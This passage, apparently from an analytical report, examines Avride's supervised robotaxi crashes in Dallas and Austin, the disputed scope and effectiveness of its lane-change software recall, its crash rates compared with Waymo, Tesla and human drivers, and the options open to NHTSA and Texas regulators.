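The recall documents contain three different accounts of which software was recalled and when it was fixed. NHTSA's summary lists only versions before RC-01-05, which Avride released on 5 January. Avride credits all three releases with the fix and calls RC-03-26, fully installed on 27 April, the "final remedy". But where the form identifies the recalled equipment, Avride lists all versions before the 14 July release. By that definition, a car in Dallas in June was running recalled software that Avride considered fixed.

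NHTSA's summary is the most misleading of these because it joins the earliest software version to the latest deadline, in August, which applied to the operator warning. It gives the impression that some cars still had the previous December's software in late August and were waiting for a fix.

The two accounts lead to different explanations of the lane-change crash in February, when an Avride car going 2 mph turned into a pickup that was passing it. Avride had released both January updates by then. If NHTSA is right that RC-01-05 cured the defect, either this car had not received the update or the crash had another cause. If Avride's account is right, the fix was still incomplete in February, and the remaining defect may have caused the crash.

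*Report 31101-14150* does not show whether the car had RC-01-23, because Avride gave the version only as "v1.0", as it did in the other reports ODI cited. The crash date does not help much either. RC-03-26 took about a month to reach every car, and if RC-01-23 took as long, some cars would not have had it until late February.

The reports that Avride filed in May, the month ODI opened its investigation, include software release names. These support Avride's claim that it had replaced the older software by 27 April. Four of the April crashes in Dallas involved cars running RC-01-23, but every car in the reports from May and June had RC-03-27 or a newer release. The software on the Austin test cars varied more. In April, one was running RC-02-13, a release that Avride does not mention in the recall, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14899* (2026). Another already had RC-04-17,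 according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14871* (2026). Both cars were stopped at red lights when other drivers hit them from behind.

### Two more sideways collisions

The strongest evidence against the fix is an April crash in Austin. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14818* (2026), an Avride car in the right lane approached a work truck blocking its way. The car signaled and began moving left at 11 mph, and its left side hit the right side of a pickup driving straight in the left lane. Both vehicles were damaged. Avride did not suggest that the pickup had sped up or left its lane.

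The April crash was almost a repeat of the December crash in which a car moved left around a parked pickup and hit a van. Unlike the December car, the April car was running RC-03-27, which, judging by its name, came one day after the last release credited with the fix.

None of the crash reports from April to June lists RC-03-26, which suggests that the cars received that update as RC-03-27. If so, the car had all three updates and still changed lanes into a vehicle beside it. If RC-03-27 was instead a separate version without the new restrictions, Avride's passenger service in Dallas also lacked them in April and May, when its cars there were running RC-03-27.

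The Austin crash also fits the behavior quoted in NHTSA's information request better than the two April crashes in Dallas do, so it may be one of the incidents ODI added after opening the case.

The car that touched an SUV in June while turning left from a middle lane was running RC-04-17, according to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the report, so it should have had every restriction. Avride's definition of the defect includes any lateral maneuver into an adjacent lane without yielding, which seems to cover this turn. But the fix blocks lane changes, and the software may have treated the movement as a turn and so not blocked it.

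The table lists the five known crashes since December 2025 in which, by Avride's account, its car moved sideways into a vehicle beside it.

| Report | Month | City | Version on the form | Updates released by then | Avride car's maneuver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13616 | December | Dallas | v1.0 | None | Lane change around a parked pickup |
| 13624 | December | Dallas | v1.0 | None | Lane change |
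| 14150 | February | Dallas | v1.0 | First two | Lane change in slow traffic |
| 14818 | April | Austin | RC-03-27 | All three | Lane change around a work truck |
| 15587 | June | Dallas | RC-04-17 | All three | Left turn from a middle lane |

Avride had reported both later crashes by July, before its Safety Board met. In its recall report, Avride mentioned neither crash and said the three updates "resolved" the condition on all affected vehicles. The Austin crash alone shows that this claim is too strong.

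The updates may still have made such crashes rarer. There were two in December and three in the next six months. Suppose that the updates had no effect and each of the five crashes was equally likely to happen in any of the seven months. The chance that at least two of them would fall in December is

1 − (6/7)⁵ − 5 × (1/7) × (6/7)⁴ ≈ 15%.

So the drop after December could easily be luck. It would be stronger evidence of improvement if the cars drove fewer miles in December than in later months. They probably did, because the Dallas service had just opened.

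The period after 27 April provides even less evidence about whether the updates worked. From December to March there were three sideways collisions, or 0.75 a month. At that rate, and with the same mileage, Avride could expect 1.5 in May and June. The chance of getting one or none would be *e*^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5), or about 56%, even if the last update had done nothing. Avride would need about four months without any such collision before the probability of having none, if the update had done nothing, fell to 5%.

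### The crashes of May and June

Avride reported at least 14 crashes in May and June, after it had finished installing the fix. It also reported at least eight in April. Some of those may have happened in the last three days of the month, but the public reports don't include the day of each crash.

| What happened in May and June, by Avride's account | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Avride car moved sideways into another vehicle | 1 |
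| Avride car stopped or braked during a lane change, and a collision followed behind it | 2 |
| Avride car touched a door that was opening | 1 |
| Another driver moved into the Avride car's path | 8 |
| Another driver hit the Avride car from behind | 2 |

The two crashes in the second row are borderline. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15099* (2026), an Avride car in Dallas pulled away from a traffic light in the center lane and began moving left. The passenger car behind it also moved left and tried to overtake. The Avride car detected it and braked, the passenger car braked too, and a box truck hit the passenger car from behind. The Avride car touched neither vehicle, but the crash looks like a lane-change collision because the form lists the passenger car as the Avride car's crash partner.

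Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15100* (2026) describes a crash in the rain. An Avride car was moving from the right lane into the middle lane as a car on the far side moved into the same lane without signaling. The Avride car stopped, and so did the traffic behind it, including a second Avride car. Another driver then hit the second Avride car from behind.

In both cases the software detected a conflict and gave way, as Avride says the updates require, so neither should count as a failure of the fix. But the fix can create a risk, because a car that abandons a lane change by stopping in traffic may cause a collision behind it. In the first case, the Avride car might have avoided the problem by checking sooner whether the driver behind was about to overtake. Avride did not say which of the two cars began moving left first.

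A crash in April raises a similar concern about stopping. A car running RC-01-23 slowed to a stop in the left lane of a Dallas street at night, and an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup in the next lane, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15016* (2026). Avride did not explain why its car stopped.

### What the recall leaves out

ODI opened its investigation into three kinds of driving behavior, but the recall addresses only lane changes and similar movements. By Avride's accounts, the recall covers three of the 16 crashes. Avride did not say in the recall report whether it considered the other behaviors safe or had already corrected them.

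One of the problems does seem to have improved. In December and January, three Avride cars rear-ended other vehicles. None of the 40 known crashes from February to June happened that way. Avride may have fixed this without a recall, or the operators may have become quicker to brake.

There is less sign of progress with vehicles that enter the Avride car's lane. This accounts for eight of the 14 crashes in May and June:

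- Two SUVs ran red lights, one in Austin in *Report 31101-15148* (2026) and one in Dallas in *Report 31101-15189* (2026). Both vehicles in the Dallas crash needed a tow.
- Two drivers pulled out of parking lots. In *Report 31101-14898* (2026), a pickup left a hotel without stopping and hit an Avride car going 21 mph. In *Report 31101-15501* (2026), an SUV that had been waiting for a gap drove out abruptly, and the safety operator tried to avoid it but could not.
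- Two drivers changed lanes into an Avride car. One crossed two lanes at once in *Report 31101-14974* (2026). The other, in *Report 31101-15391* (2026), moved over without signaling when the traffic ahead stopped.
- Two SUVs failed to stop where they should have. One turned the wrong way into a one-way street in *Report 31101-15475* (2026), and the other drove into a four-way intersection in a parking lot in *Report 31101-15578* (2026).

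Avride did not mention its software braking or steering away in any of the eight. Some of these drivers may have left it no time to do either. But a careful driver might have expected the SUV behind stopped traffic to change lanes, and slowed down. The Avride car was slightly behind the SUV and going only 15 mph.

The remaining crashes in this period provide little evidence about the software. In June, pickups rear-ended an Avride car that had stopped at a flashing red light in *Report 31101-15554* (2026) and another that was slowing to turn in *Report 31101-15555* (2026). The worst damage came in April in Dallas, when a car ran a red light and hit the side of an Avride car entering the intersection on yellow at 29 mph. The Avride car's air bags deployed. Avride first reported minor injuries, then corrected this in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14813* (2026) to say that its safety operator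 was unhurt.

The recall also leaves out stationary objects, although Avride's cars have now touched at least three open doors. One was the pickup door in December, and a later one was the rear door of an SUV unloading in a Dallas drop-off zone. The SUV's door was already open when the Avride car started to pass at 6 mph and hit it with its right mirror. Avride filed Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14923* (2026) in May, but the crash happened in April on a car running RC-01-23, so it doesn't test the final update. It shows that the first two updates did not make the cars leave enough room beside an open door.

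The third door crash is harder to judge because Avride did not report how far away its car was when the door opened. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15477* (2026), someone in a parked car opened the driver's door into the road in June as an Avride car approached. Avride wrote that there was not enough room to open the door safely, and that its car, which was running RC-04-17, "continued traveling straight ahead" and touched the door with its left mirror at 4 mph. At that speed, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard can stop in about 4 feet.

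## How does Avride's crash record compare with that of other fleets and human drivers?

Avride's cars appear to crash much more often per mile than Waymo's driverless cars, even though Avride keeps a safety operator at the wheel. The comparison with human drivers is less certain, because Avride has driven few miles and has published only running totals. The types of crash are more informative. In four years of national data, no supervised car ran into the vehicle ahead with its automated driving system (ADS) engaged at impact. Avride reported three such collisions in two months, although its operator braked before one of them.

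### Has Avride's crash rate fallen?

Avride told The Autopian that its incidents had declined relative to mileage. Checking this claim would require monthly crash counts and mileage. The crash reports provide the counts, but Avride's published figures are too coarse to show monthly mileage. *Avride achieves 60,000 autonomous Uber rides and doubles service area in Dallas* (Alvarez, 2026) reports more than 1.3 million autonomous miles by 5 June, including 1 million since the start of the year. Both figures include testing and passenger service. In the interview published in November, Avride said the total was above 2 million.

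Avride's monthly number of crashes has barely changed. The company reported at least 16 in December and January, 18 in February and March, eight in April, and 14 in May and June, or seven to nine a month. Crashes per mile therefore fell only if the cars drove more.

Avride's fleet probably drove more miles in May and June than in December and January. The Dallas service opened in December, and Awan (2026), in *Avride AV fleet scales to 200 cars*, reported on 30 April that Avride had added "dozens" of vehicles. The fleet had 16 crashes in December and January and 14 in May and June. If mileage doubled between the two periods and the crash rate stayed the same, about 20 of the 30 crashes should have happened in May and June, and the chance of 14 or fewer is about 2%. If mileage did not grow, the drop from 16 to 14 is no evidence of improvement.

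Avride's claim is therefore plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. The fleet's monthly mileage may also have stopped growing. The fleet averaged about 190,000 miles a month from January to early June. Its total then rose from 1.3 million miles in June to 2 million by the autumn interview, which is between 140,000 and 230,000 a month, depending on the interview's date. If monthly mileage has leveled off, any further drop in the crash rate has to come from fewer crashes.

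### What 16 crashes can show

Even a fleet whose driving never changes will have more crashes in some months than in others. Analysts usually allow for this with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent, fairly rare events occur in a fixed period. For a count of 16 crashes in four months, the 95% range for the long-run four-month average is about 9 to 26. If Avride's average were 9, it would have 16 or more crashes in only about one four-month period in 40. If the average were 26, a count of 16 or fewer would be just as rare.

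The table converts the crash count into a rate using three assumed mileages for December to March, none of which is Avride's own figure for the period. The lowest assumes the fleet did most of its 2026 driving in the spring. The middle one spreads that driving evenly and adds a little for December. The highest is an upper limit because it counts every autonomous mile Avride had announced by June.

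| Assumed miles, December to March | ODI's 16 crashes, per million miles | All 34 known crashes, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 40 (23 to 65) | 85 (59 to 119) |
| 600,000 | 27 (15 to 43) | 57 (39 to 79) |
| 1.3 million | 12 (7 to 20) | 26 (18 to 37) |

The ranges in brackets account only for chance, not for how ODI chose its 16 crashes, so the right-hand column is better for comparing Avride with other fleets.

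### Why raw counts mislead

The Next Web compared Avride's 16 crashes with 14 by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin and called Waymo's record the benchmark. But Waymo has reported far more crashes than either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, sorted through the national crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept 736 crashes. Waymo accounted for 488 of them, compared with 53 for Zoox, because Waymo drove much more.

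Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) is mainly about the missing mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, and no law requires other companies to do the same. IIHS wants NHTSA to require mileage from every company, and Waymo supports better reporting. Outsiders know how many crashes Zoox has reported but can't calculate its crash rate.

Tesla has released a little more data. According to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*, the company reported four crashes in the first 250,000 miles of its Austin service, all driven with a human monitor on board. That is 16 per million miles, with a 95% range of about 4 to 41. This is the closest published comparison for Avride, since both companies had employees on board and reported under the same rules. Avride had at least 42 crashes from December to April, or at least 32 per million miles if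 it drove no more than 1.3 million miles. Avride's rate looks higher, but Tesla's four crashes are too few to be sure. Tesla has also driven far fewer miles than Waymo without anyone supervising, roughly 380,000 by July 2026 according to the electric-vehicle site Electrek.

Avride's crash record is also hard to compare with that of human drivers, because about half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. A robotaxi company has to report minor contacts that two private drivers wouldn't bother to report.

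Whether Tesla's rate of 16 crashes per million miles is higher or lower than that of human drivers depends on the benchmark. It is about four times the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the cities IIHS studied. But a study of 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco, by two university institutes and Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, found more than 50 collisions of any kind per million miles, about three times Tesla's rate.

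On the middle mileage assumption, Avride's 57 crashes per million miles is close to the ride-hail rate, which makes "16 crashes in four months" less shocking than it sounds. The comparison is still a weak defense, because Cruise had a commercial interest in a high human benchmark, San Francisco is harder to drive in than most of Dallas, and Avride does not have to report the lightest bumps by other drivers. Avride's cars also had both software and a trained person to prevent crashes.

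### The best evidence on Waymo

IIHS tried to solve the reporting problem by reading the crash accounts. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 reports, removed duplicates to get 977 incidents, and dropped those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or occurred under manual control. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22%.

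Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate for crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

Waymo's record in Austin is a warning against judging Avride on too few miles. Waymo had two police-reportable crashes there in 555,000 driverless miles, a rate 3% above the human one. The 95% range was 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's true rate could have been far below or far above the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million driverless miles in Austin, and its own figures show 0.52 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.25, a difference that 555,000 miles had been too few to show.

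Electrek raised the same objection to the IIHS study as a whole, since many types of crash had happened once or not at all. The paper has other weaknesses, most of which Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. It is a preprint, judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the companies supply the crash narratives. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a fleet can beat it without being safe.

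Waymo's own analysis covers more driving, 271 million miles through June 2026, and finds 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Waymo chose the methods, but it has published them in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. One of its choices works in its favor: it raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of such crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

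Waymo's results by crash type are relevant because Avride often points to other drivers when explaining its crashes. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15, a 96% reduction. Both figures include crashes regardless of fault. In a typical two-car crash one driver is mostly to blame, so a fleet that only stopped causing crashes would cut its total by about half. Waymo's larger reduction means that its cars also avoided most of the crashes that other drivers would have started, although some of the difference may come from choosing easier routes, which the benchmark only partly corrects for. An ADS can apparently do a lot to avoid a crash with a driver who runs a stop sign, at least when it has enough warning.

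### Avride on the same scale

Many of Avride's crashes were too minor for a police report, so the full set can't be used directly in these comparisons. But at least seven clearly qualify. Air bags went off in at least five Avride cars between December and April, and Teoh and colleagues treated any crash with an air bag deployment as police-reportable. In two more crashes, both vehicles needed a tow and Avride named the Dallas police as the investigating agency.

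The next table divides these counts by the full 1.3 million miles, which favors Avride. In the other columns, the air bag figures come from Waymo and the police-reportable crash figures come from Teoh and colleagues.

| Crashes per million miles | Avride, with operator | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air bag deployed in the fleet's own car | At least 3.8 (1.2 to 9.0) | 0.05 | 1.06 (Austin: 1.95) |
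| Police-reportable | At least 5.4 (2.2 to 11.1) | 1.28 | 4.06 (Austin: 3.48) |

The gap between Avride and Waymo is hard to explain by chance. At Waymo's rate, Avride would average fewer than two police-reportable crashes in 1.3 million miles, and the chance of seven or more would be about 0.2%.

The evidence on how Avride compares with human drivers is mixed. At the average air-bag deployment rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities, the chance of five or more deployments in that distance is just over 1%, but at the rate for human drivers in Austin it is 11%. The human rate for police-reportable crashes is well within Avride's estimated range. Neither benchmark covers Dallas, where most of Avride's crashes happened, and downtown streets may be riskier than the average street in the benchmark. Choosing a comparison after the crashes are known also tends to make small probabilities look like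 stronger evidence than they are.

Avride says other drivers caused at least some of the air-bag crashes. The benchmarks also count crashes in which a careless driver hit someone else, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But a high air-bag rate could reflect the streets where Avride operates as well as its software.

The statistics do not yet support the claim that Avride's supervised cars are safer than ordinary drivers, and they give some reason to suspect that the cars are less safe.

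### Which kinds of crash are unusual?

Mileage matters less when comparing types of crash. A car that steers into a van beside it has made a mistake, however many miles it drove before that, whereas a crash in which a pickup hits a car waiting at a red light doesn't show how well the waiting car drives.

Avride's crashes can be compared with the 1,493 ADS crashes that NHTSA analyzed. Wiacek reports that 31% of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles were rear-end collisions, 21% were sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, and 20% were in a group made up mostly of backing crashes. Another 10% were single-vehicle frontal impacts, such as hitting debris or a gate. In about 60% of the crashes with the ADS engaged, the automated car was stopped.

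Most of those cars had no driver, so the better comparison for Avride is the 272 crashes in which a safety driver was on board and the automated driving system was still engaged at impact.

| Type of crash | All companies, four years | Automated car did the striking | Avride's car did the striking, December to March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 156 | 0 | 3 |
| Same-direction sideswipe | 30 | 1 | 3 |
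| Single-vehicle frontal impact | 21 | 21 | At least 3 |

In the first row, other drivers ran into the back of supervised automated cars 156 times, and the automated cars never ran into the back of another vehicle. One of Avride's three might not belong in this row, because the operator braked before the car hit the tow truck, and NHTSA's analysts could have counted that as a takeover. Excluding it would still leave two. Among crashes after a deliberate takeover, the automated car was the striking vehicle in six of 21 rear-end collisions.

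The reporting rules in force since June 2025 probably explain part of the difference, but not all of it. They leave out many light taps from behind, which raises the share of crashes in which the automated car hit the other vehicle. With zero cases out of 156, the true share for supervised cars is probably below about 2%. For Avride's two clear cases to be that small a share, other drivers would have had to hit its cars from behind about 100 times in four months, but Avride reported four such crashes.

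Avride's sideswipes are also unusual. Of the supervised cars that other vehicles sideswiped, nearly half were going straight and only about a tenth were changing lanes. However, some of the other companies may have driven few supervised miles.

The crashes involving the dumpster and the pickup door are less unusual. In NHTSA's data, supervised cars hit stationary objects 14 times and parked vehicles three times. However, the stationary objects include chains, speed bumps and gate arms, and a dumpster is much easier to see than a hanging chain.

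Avride's car was standing still in at least six of its 34 crashes (18%). A fair comparison has to leave out minor bumps, as the newer reporting rules partly do. Among Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes, the car was stationary in 28 (44%). Avride's cars were the striking vehicle, while under software control, in ten of the 34 crashes (29%), though the reporting rules somewhat inflate that share. In the IIHS sample, automated cars with a driver on board were the striking vehicle in four of 53 police-reportable crashes (8%).

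Avride's mix of crash types has since moved closer to that of other fleets, because its cars are not known to have rear-ended another vehicle after January, although their sideways collisions continued.

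## What can NHTSA do next, and how have similar cases ended?

NHTSA can close the Avride case, upgrade it to a more thorough investigation, seek another recall or check whether the August recall worked. It can also seek a fine if Avride broke the reporting rules. In 2026, Texas gained the power to suspend driverless services, but that power probably does not apply to Avride until the company removes its safety operators.

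### Where the investigation stands

PE26003 was probably still open in early December 2026, seven months after it began. NHTSA's list of its ten newest investigations, as of 2 December, goes back to 23 October and includes nothing on Avride. An upgrade would have appeared there under a new case number, so ODI probably did not make one in that period. The list would not show an earlier upgrade, such as one in September, but The Machine Record has no entry for an upgrade or a closure.

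Seven months is not unusually long. NHTSA has told car owners that it generally resolves preliminary evaluations within four months, but cases about automated driving often take longer. ODI also had to wait until August for Avride's answers.

The recall did not end the case by itself. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), ODI aims to determine the "scope, nature and severity" of problems with three driving behaviors, but the recall covers only sideways movements.

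### Closing the case or upgrading it

ODI can close a preliminary evaluation if it does not find enough evidence of a defect, or if a recall has dealt with the defect. For example, NHTSA closed a 14-month investigation of Waymo's cars in July 2025, after Waymo recalled software on about 1,200 vehicles because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Closing a case does not certify that a product is safe, and ODI can open a new one if more incidents occur.

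ODI would find it harder to justify closing the Avride case based on Avride's recall alone. It would also have to accept that Avride's cars now respond properly to stationary objects and to vehicles entering their lane, or that their failures to do so never amounted to a defect.

If ODI still suspects a defect after the first stage, it can upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, in which it collects more detailed data and may run its own tests. NHTSA's published guideline for this stage is about a year. If ODI concludes that there is a defect, it normally asks the company for a recall. Cases rarely go much further, but if the company refuses, NHTSA can announce an initial decision, hear the company's objections and order the recall. The company can challenge that order in court.

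The Tesla case shows how slow this path can be. ODI is investigating whether Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 driver-assistance system, warns drivers in time when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras. It opened the preliminary evaluation, covering about 2.4 million cars, in October 2024 and upgraded it in 2026, at least 14 months later. NHTSA was still requesting data on nine crashes in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July.

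Those nine crashes are fewer than Avride's 16, so Avride's total is not too small for an upgrade. But the Tesla investigation includes a death and covers cars that private owners drive nationwide.

An engineering analysis could fill many of the gaps in the evidence on Avride. NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode and the software version in each crash. It also asked for video, vehicle logs, graphics of the path the software planned to take, test results and internal messages. With the same data from Avride, NHTSA could calculate a crash rate for each software release and possibly identify which step of a lane change failed. The public might not see much of the data, since companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential.

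### Checking whether the recall worked

When incidents continue after a recall, ODI can open a recall query, an investigation of whether the remedy works and whether the recall covers enough vehicles. Three of the ten newest cases on NHTSA's list are recall queries, and one concerns how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

ODI began looking at that problem on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a bus that was letting students off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced some of the incidents to a 20 August software release that changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After stopping for a school bus, a car could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles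 on 10 December.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, noting that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

That majority does not prove that the fix was useless, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, leaving more time for incidents after the fix. Some of the later incidents also had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Waymo's recall had corrected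 an error in the software's logic, but that correction could not protect against a wrong answer from a person.

Avride's recall may also leave some causes of sideways collisions unfixed. Its block on lane changes did not prevent the June collision in Dallas, which happened during a left turn.

ODI can open a recall query without many incidents. In October 2026 it opened one into Ford Maverick pickups whose rear-view camera image could freeze, after five complaints from owners whose trucks had already had the recall repair. Ford had reported more failures, but NHTSA redacted the number. Avride's cars had two sideways collisions after the updates that supposedly fixed the problem, and both are better documented than a typical owner's complaint.

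While PE26003 is open, ODI does not need a separate query because it is already examining what Avride did after each crash. A query becomes more likely if ODI closes the case and the collisions continue. ODI opened the Waymo query 11 months after the recall and the Ford query about two years after.

Avride might also have to file another recall. The August recall, as defined most broadly, already covers the software in the April and June collisions, so the open question about those crashes is whether the remedy was good enough. If the same defect made a car running a later release steer into a vehicle beside it, Avride would have to extend the recall or file a new one. It would also need a new recall for any defect in how the cars respond to open doors, dumpsters or drivers who cut in.

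Anyone may also petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect, and the agency must grant or deny the request. Four of the ten newest cases on its list are petitions, which ODI took between two and four months to open. A Dallas resident or a driver hit by an Avride car could file a petition if ODI closed the investigation.

### When NHTSA can impose a fine

NHTSA can fine companies for breaking the rules on recalls, crash reports and information requests, but not for the crashes themselves. The maximum, as adjusted in 2025, is about $28,000 for each violation and $139 million for a related series of violations. Penalties for robotaxi companies have been much smaller. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports on a San Francisco crash almost a year earlier omitted that the robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

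The most obvious question for Avride is the timing of the recall. The company met the five-day deadline, but a manufacturer can't postpone that deadline indefinitely by not deciding whether a defect exists. NHTSA can argue that Avride should have recognized the defect earlier, since the company began correcting it in January. To make a case, the agency would need evidence, such as internal messages or test reports, that someone at Avride understood the pattern well before the summer review. NHTSA has not publicly accused Avride of reporting late.

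### Fix first, file later

Avride, like other robotaxi companies, updated its cars before filing the recall. Cruise did the same in 2022. On 3 June that year, one of its driverless cars was turning left in San Francisco when it collided with a Toyota Prius that was going 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. Cruise updated the software in July, and NHTSA published the recall of 80 cars on 1 September. Cruise said the filing was voluntary and did not change its current operations, according to Claims Journal's *GM's Cruise Recalls 80 Self-Driving Cars Due to Risk of Crash*.

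The Cruise recall is relevant to Avride's argument that other drivers "precipitated" many of its crashes, because Cruise reported a defect even though the Prius driver was speeding. Cruise's software could wrongly predict another vehicle's path or react too little when that path suddenly changed.

Zoox recalled the software on 332 vehicles in December 2025, without having had a collision. On 26 August, a Zoox robotaxi had made a wide right turn and stopped partly in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its driving data and found 62 cases of its cars crossing a lane line unnecessarily. It discussed them with NHTSA, released a partial fix on 7 November and a fuller one on 19 December, and filed the recall three days later.

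| Company | Vehicles recalled | First incident described | Fix finished, by the company's account | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 80 | 3 June 2022 | July 2022 | Published 1 September 2022 |
| Waymo | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | Filed 10 December 2025 |
| Zoox | 332 | 26 August 2025 | 19 December 2025 | Filed 22 December 2025 |
| Avride | 223 | December 2025 | 27 April 2026 | Filed 19 August 2026 |

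Avride filed 114 days after finishing its fix, compared with 23 days for Waymo and three for Zoox. It also disclosed less than Zoox, which gave the number of incidents and three causes: mislabeled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection.

There is a strong case for letting companies fix software without waiting for NHTSA's approval, because waiting would keep faulty software on the road longer. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, whereas an ordinary recall depends on owners taking their cars to a dealer, and some never do. The agency still has some influence because it follows up on crash reports. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) credits these follow-ups with prompting seven recalls and contributing to seven formal investigations between June 2025 and July 2026.

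The weakness is that the company defines the defect, designs and tests the remedy, and reports that it worked. Nobody outside the company has to confirm the result before the cars carry passengers again. When Waymo announced its school-bus recall, it said its fixes were sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district continued to record violations with cameras on its buses and had documented 23 incidents by late January, Education Week (2026) reported.

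Austin's school buses happened to have cameras whose footage could be used to check Waymo's claim. No one has an equivalent record of Avride's lane changes, so the public must rely on the collisions that Avride reports. NHTSA could ask for better evidence without slowing remote updates. For example, Avride could replay its December, February, April and June collisions in a simulator and show NHTSA what each software release would have done.

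### Does Texas's new law cover Avride?

A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorization before they carry passengers or goods commercially in automated vehicles "without a human driver". The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, three weeks after ODI opened the Avride case, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

Whether Avride needs authorization now depends on whether its safety operator counts as a human driver. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle who "controls all or part of the dynamic driving task" and lists monitoring the road as part of that task. An operator who watches the road and can brake seems to fit this definition. But one could argue that the operator has nothing to control until a takeover, because the law defines an engaged automated driving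 system as performing the entire task.

The first reading is more natural, since the law is evidently about cars with nobody ready to drive. TxDMV's website defines commercial activity as operation without a human driver, although some sentences on the same page suggest that every commercial automated vehicle needs authorization. The department's adopted rule, *Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), also ties the requirement to operation without a human driver. Avride therefore probably does not need authorization for its present service, but will need it for the driverless rides it told Koetsier it plans to start in 2027. Running those rides without authorization would be a misdemeanor, with each day a separate offense.

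Getting authorization should not be difficult. The applicant must state that its vehicles are registered and insured, comply with federal law, carry a recording device, and can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. It must also give the state police a plan for how emergency crews should handle the cars, which Avride has already written. The department must approve an application that meets these conditions. It does not test the driving or review crash records, and an open NHTSA investigation is not a ground for refusal. The authorization is free and does not expire.

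The state's power to suspend a service is also narrow. TxDMV can act on safety grounds only if the vehicle's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) defines serious bodily injury as death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, or lasting loss of a bodily function. Even then, the department must first give the company time to correct the problem and certify that it is fixed. The department can suspend, revoke or restrict the authorization only if the company fails to do this, and the company can appeal.

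The 16 crashes on ODI's list, with one alleged minor injury, would probably not meet that threshold. A series of side impacts at 30 mph might, because such a crash could easily cause a serious injury.

### Cities, police and Uber

Texas forbids its cities and other local bodies to regulate the operation of automated vehicles, so Dallas and Austin cannot cap the size of Avride's fleet, close a neighborhood to it or require it to share data. Avride voluntarily stopped testing around Mueller Lake after one of its cars killed a duck. The school districts in Austin and Atlanta could only ask Waymo to stay away at pick-up and drop-off times.

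Local police can still enforce traffic law. Under the 2025 act, the automated driving system is legally the vehicle's operator while engaged, and any citation goes to the vehicle's owner or the authorization holder. If an Avride car changes lanes unsafely while driving itself, the ticket should therefore go to Avride, which owns the cars, not the person in the driver's seat. ODI did not mention any citations in the 16 crashes.

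Uber also has duties under Texas law, which treats a company that arranges rides in automated vehicles through an app as a transportation network company, just as it treats Uber's ordinary ride-hailing business. Uber needs a state permit and may offer cars that it owns or that another company operates under contract. The insurance rules for ride-hailing drivers also apply to automated cars and require at least $1 million of liability coverage during a ride.

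Federal law still makes Avride, not Uber, responsible for finding and fixing defects in the software. But Uber can act faster than any regulator, because it decides which cars its app sends to riders. It could stop offering Avride's cars, or require evidence about the lane-change fix before the cars run without operators. Its financial stake in Avride gives it access and influence, but also a reason to keep the service going.

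### Federal policy in 2026

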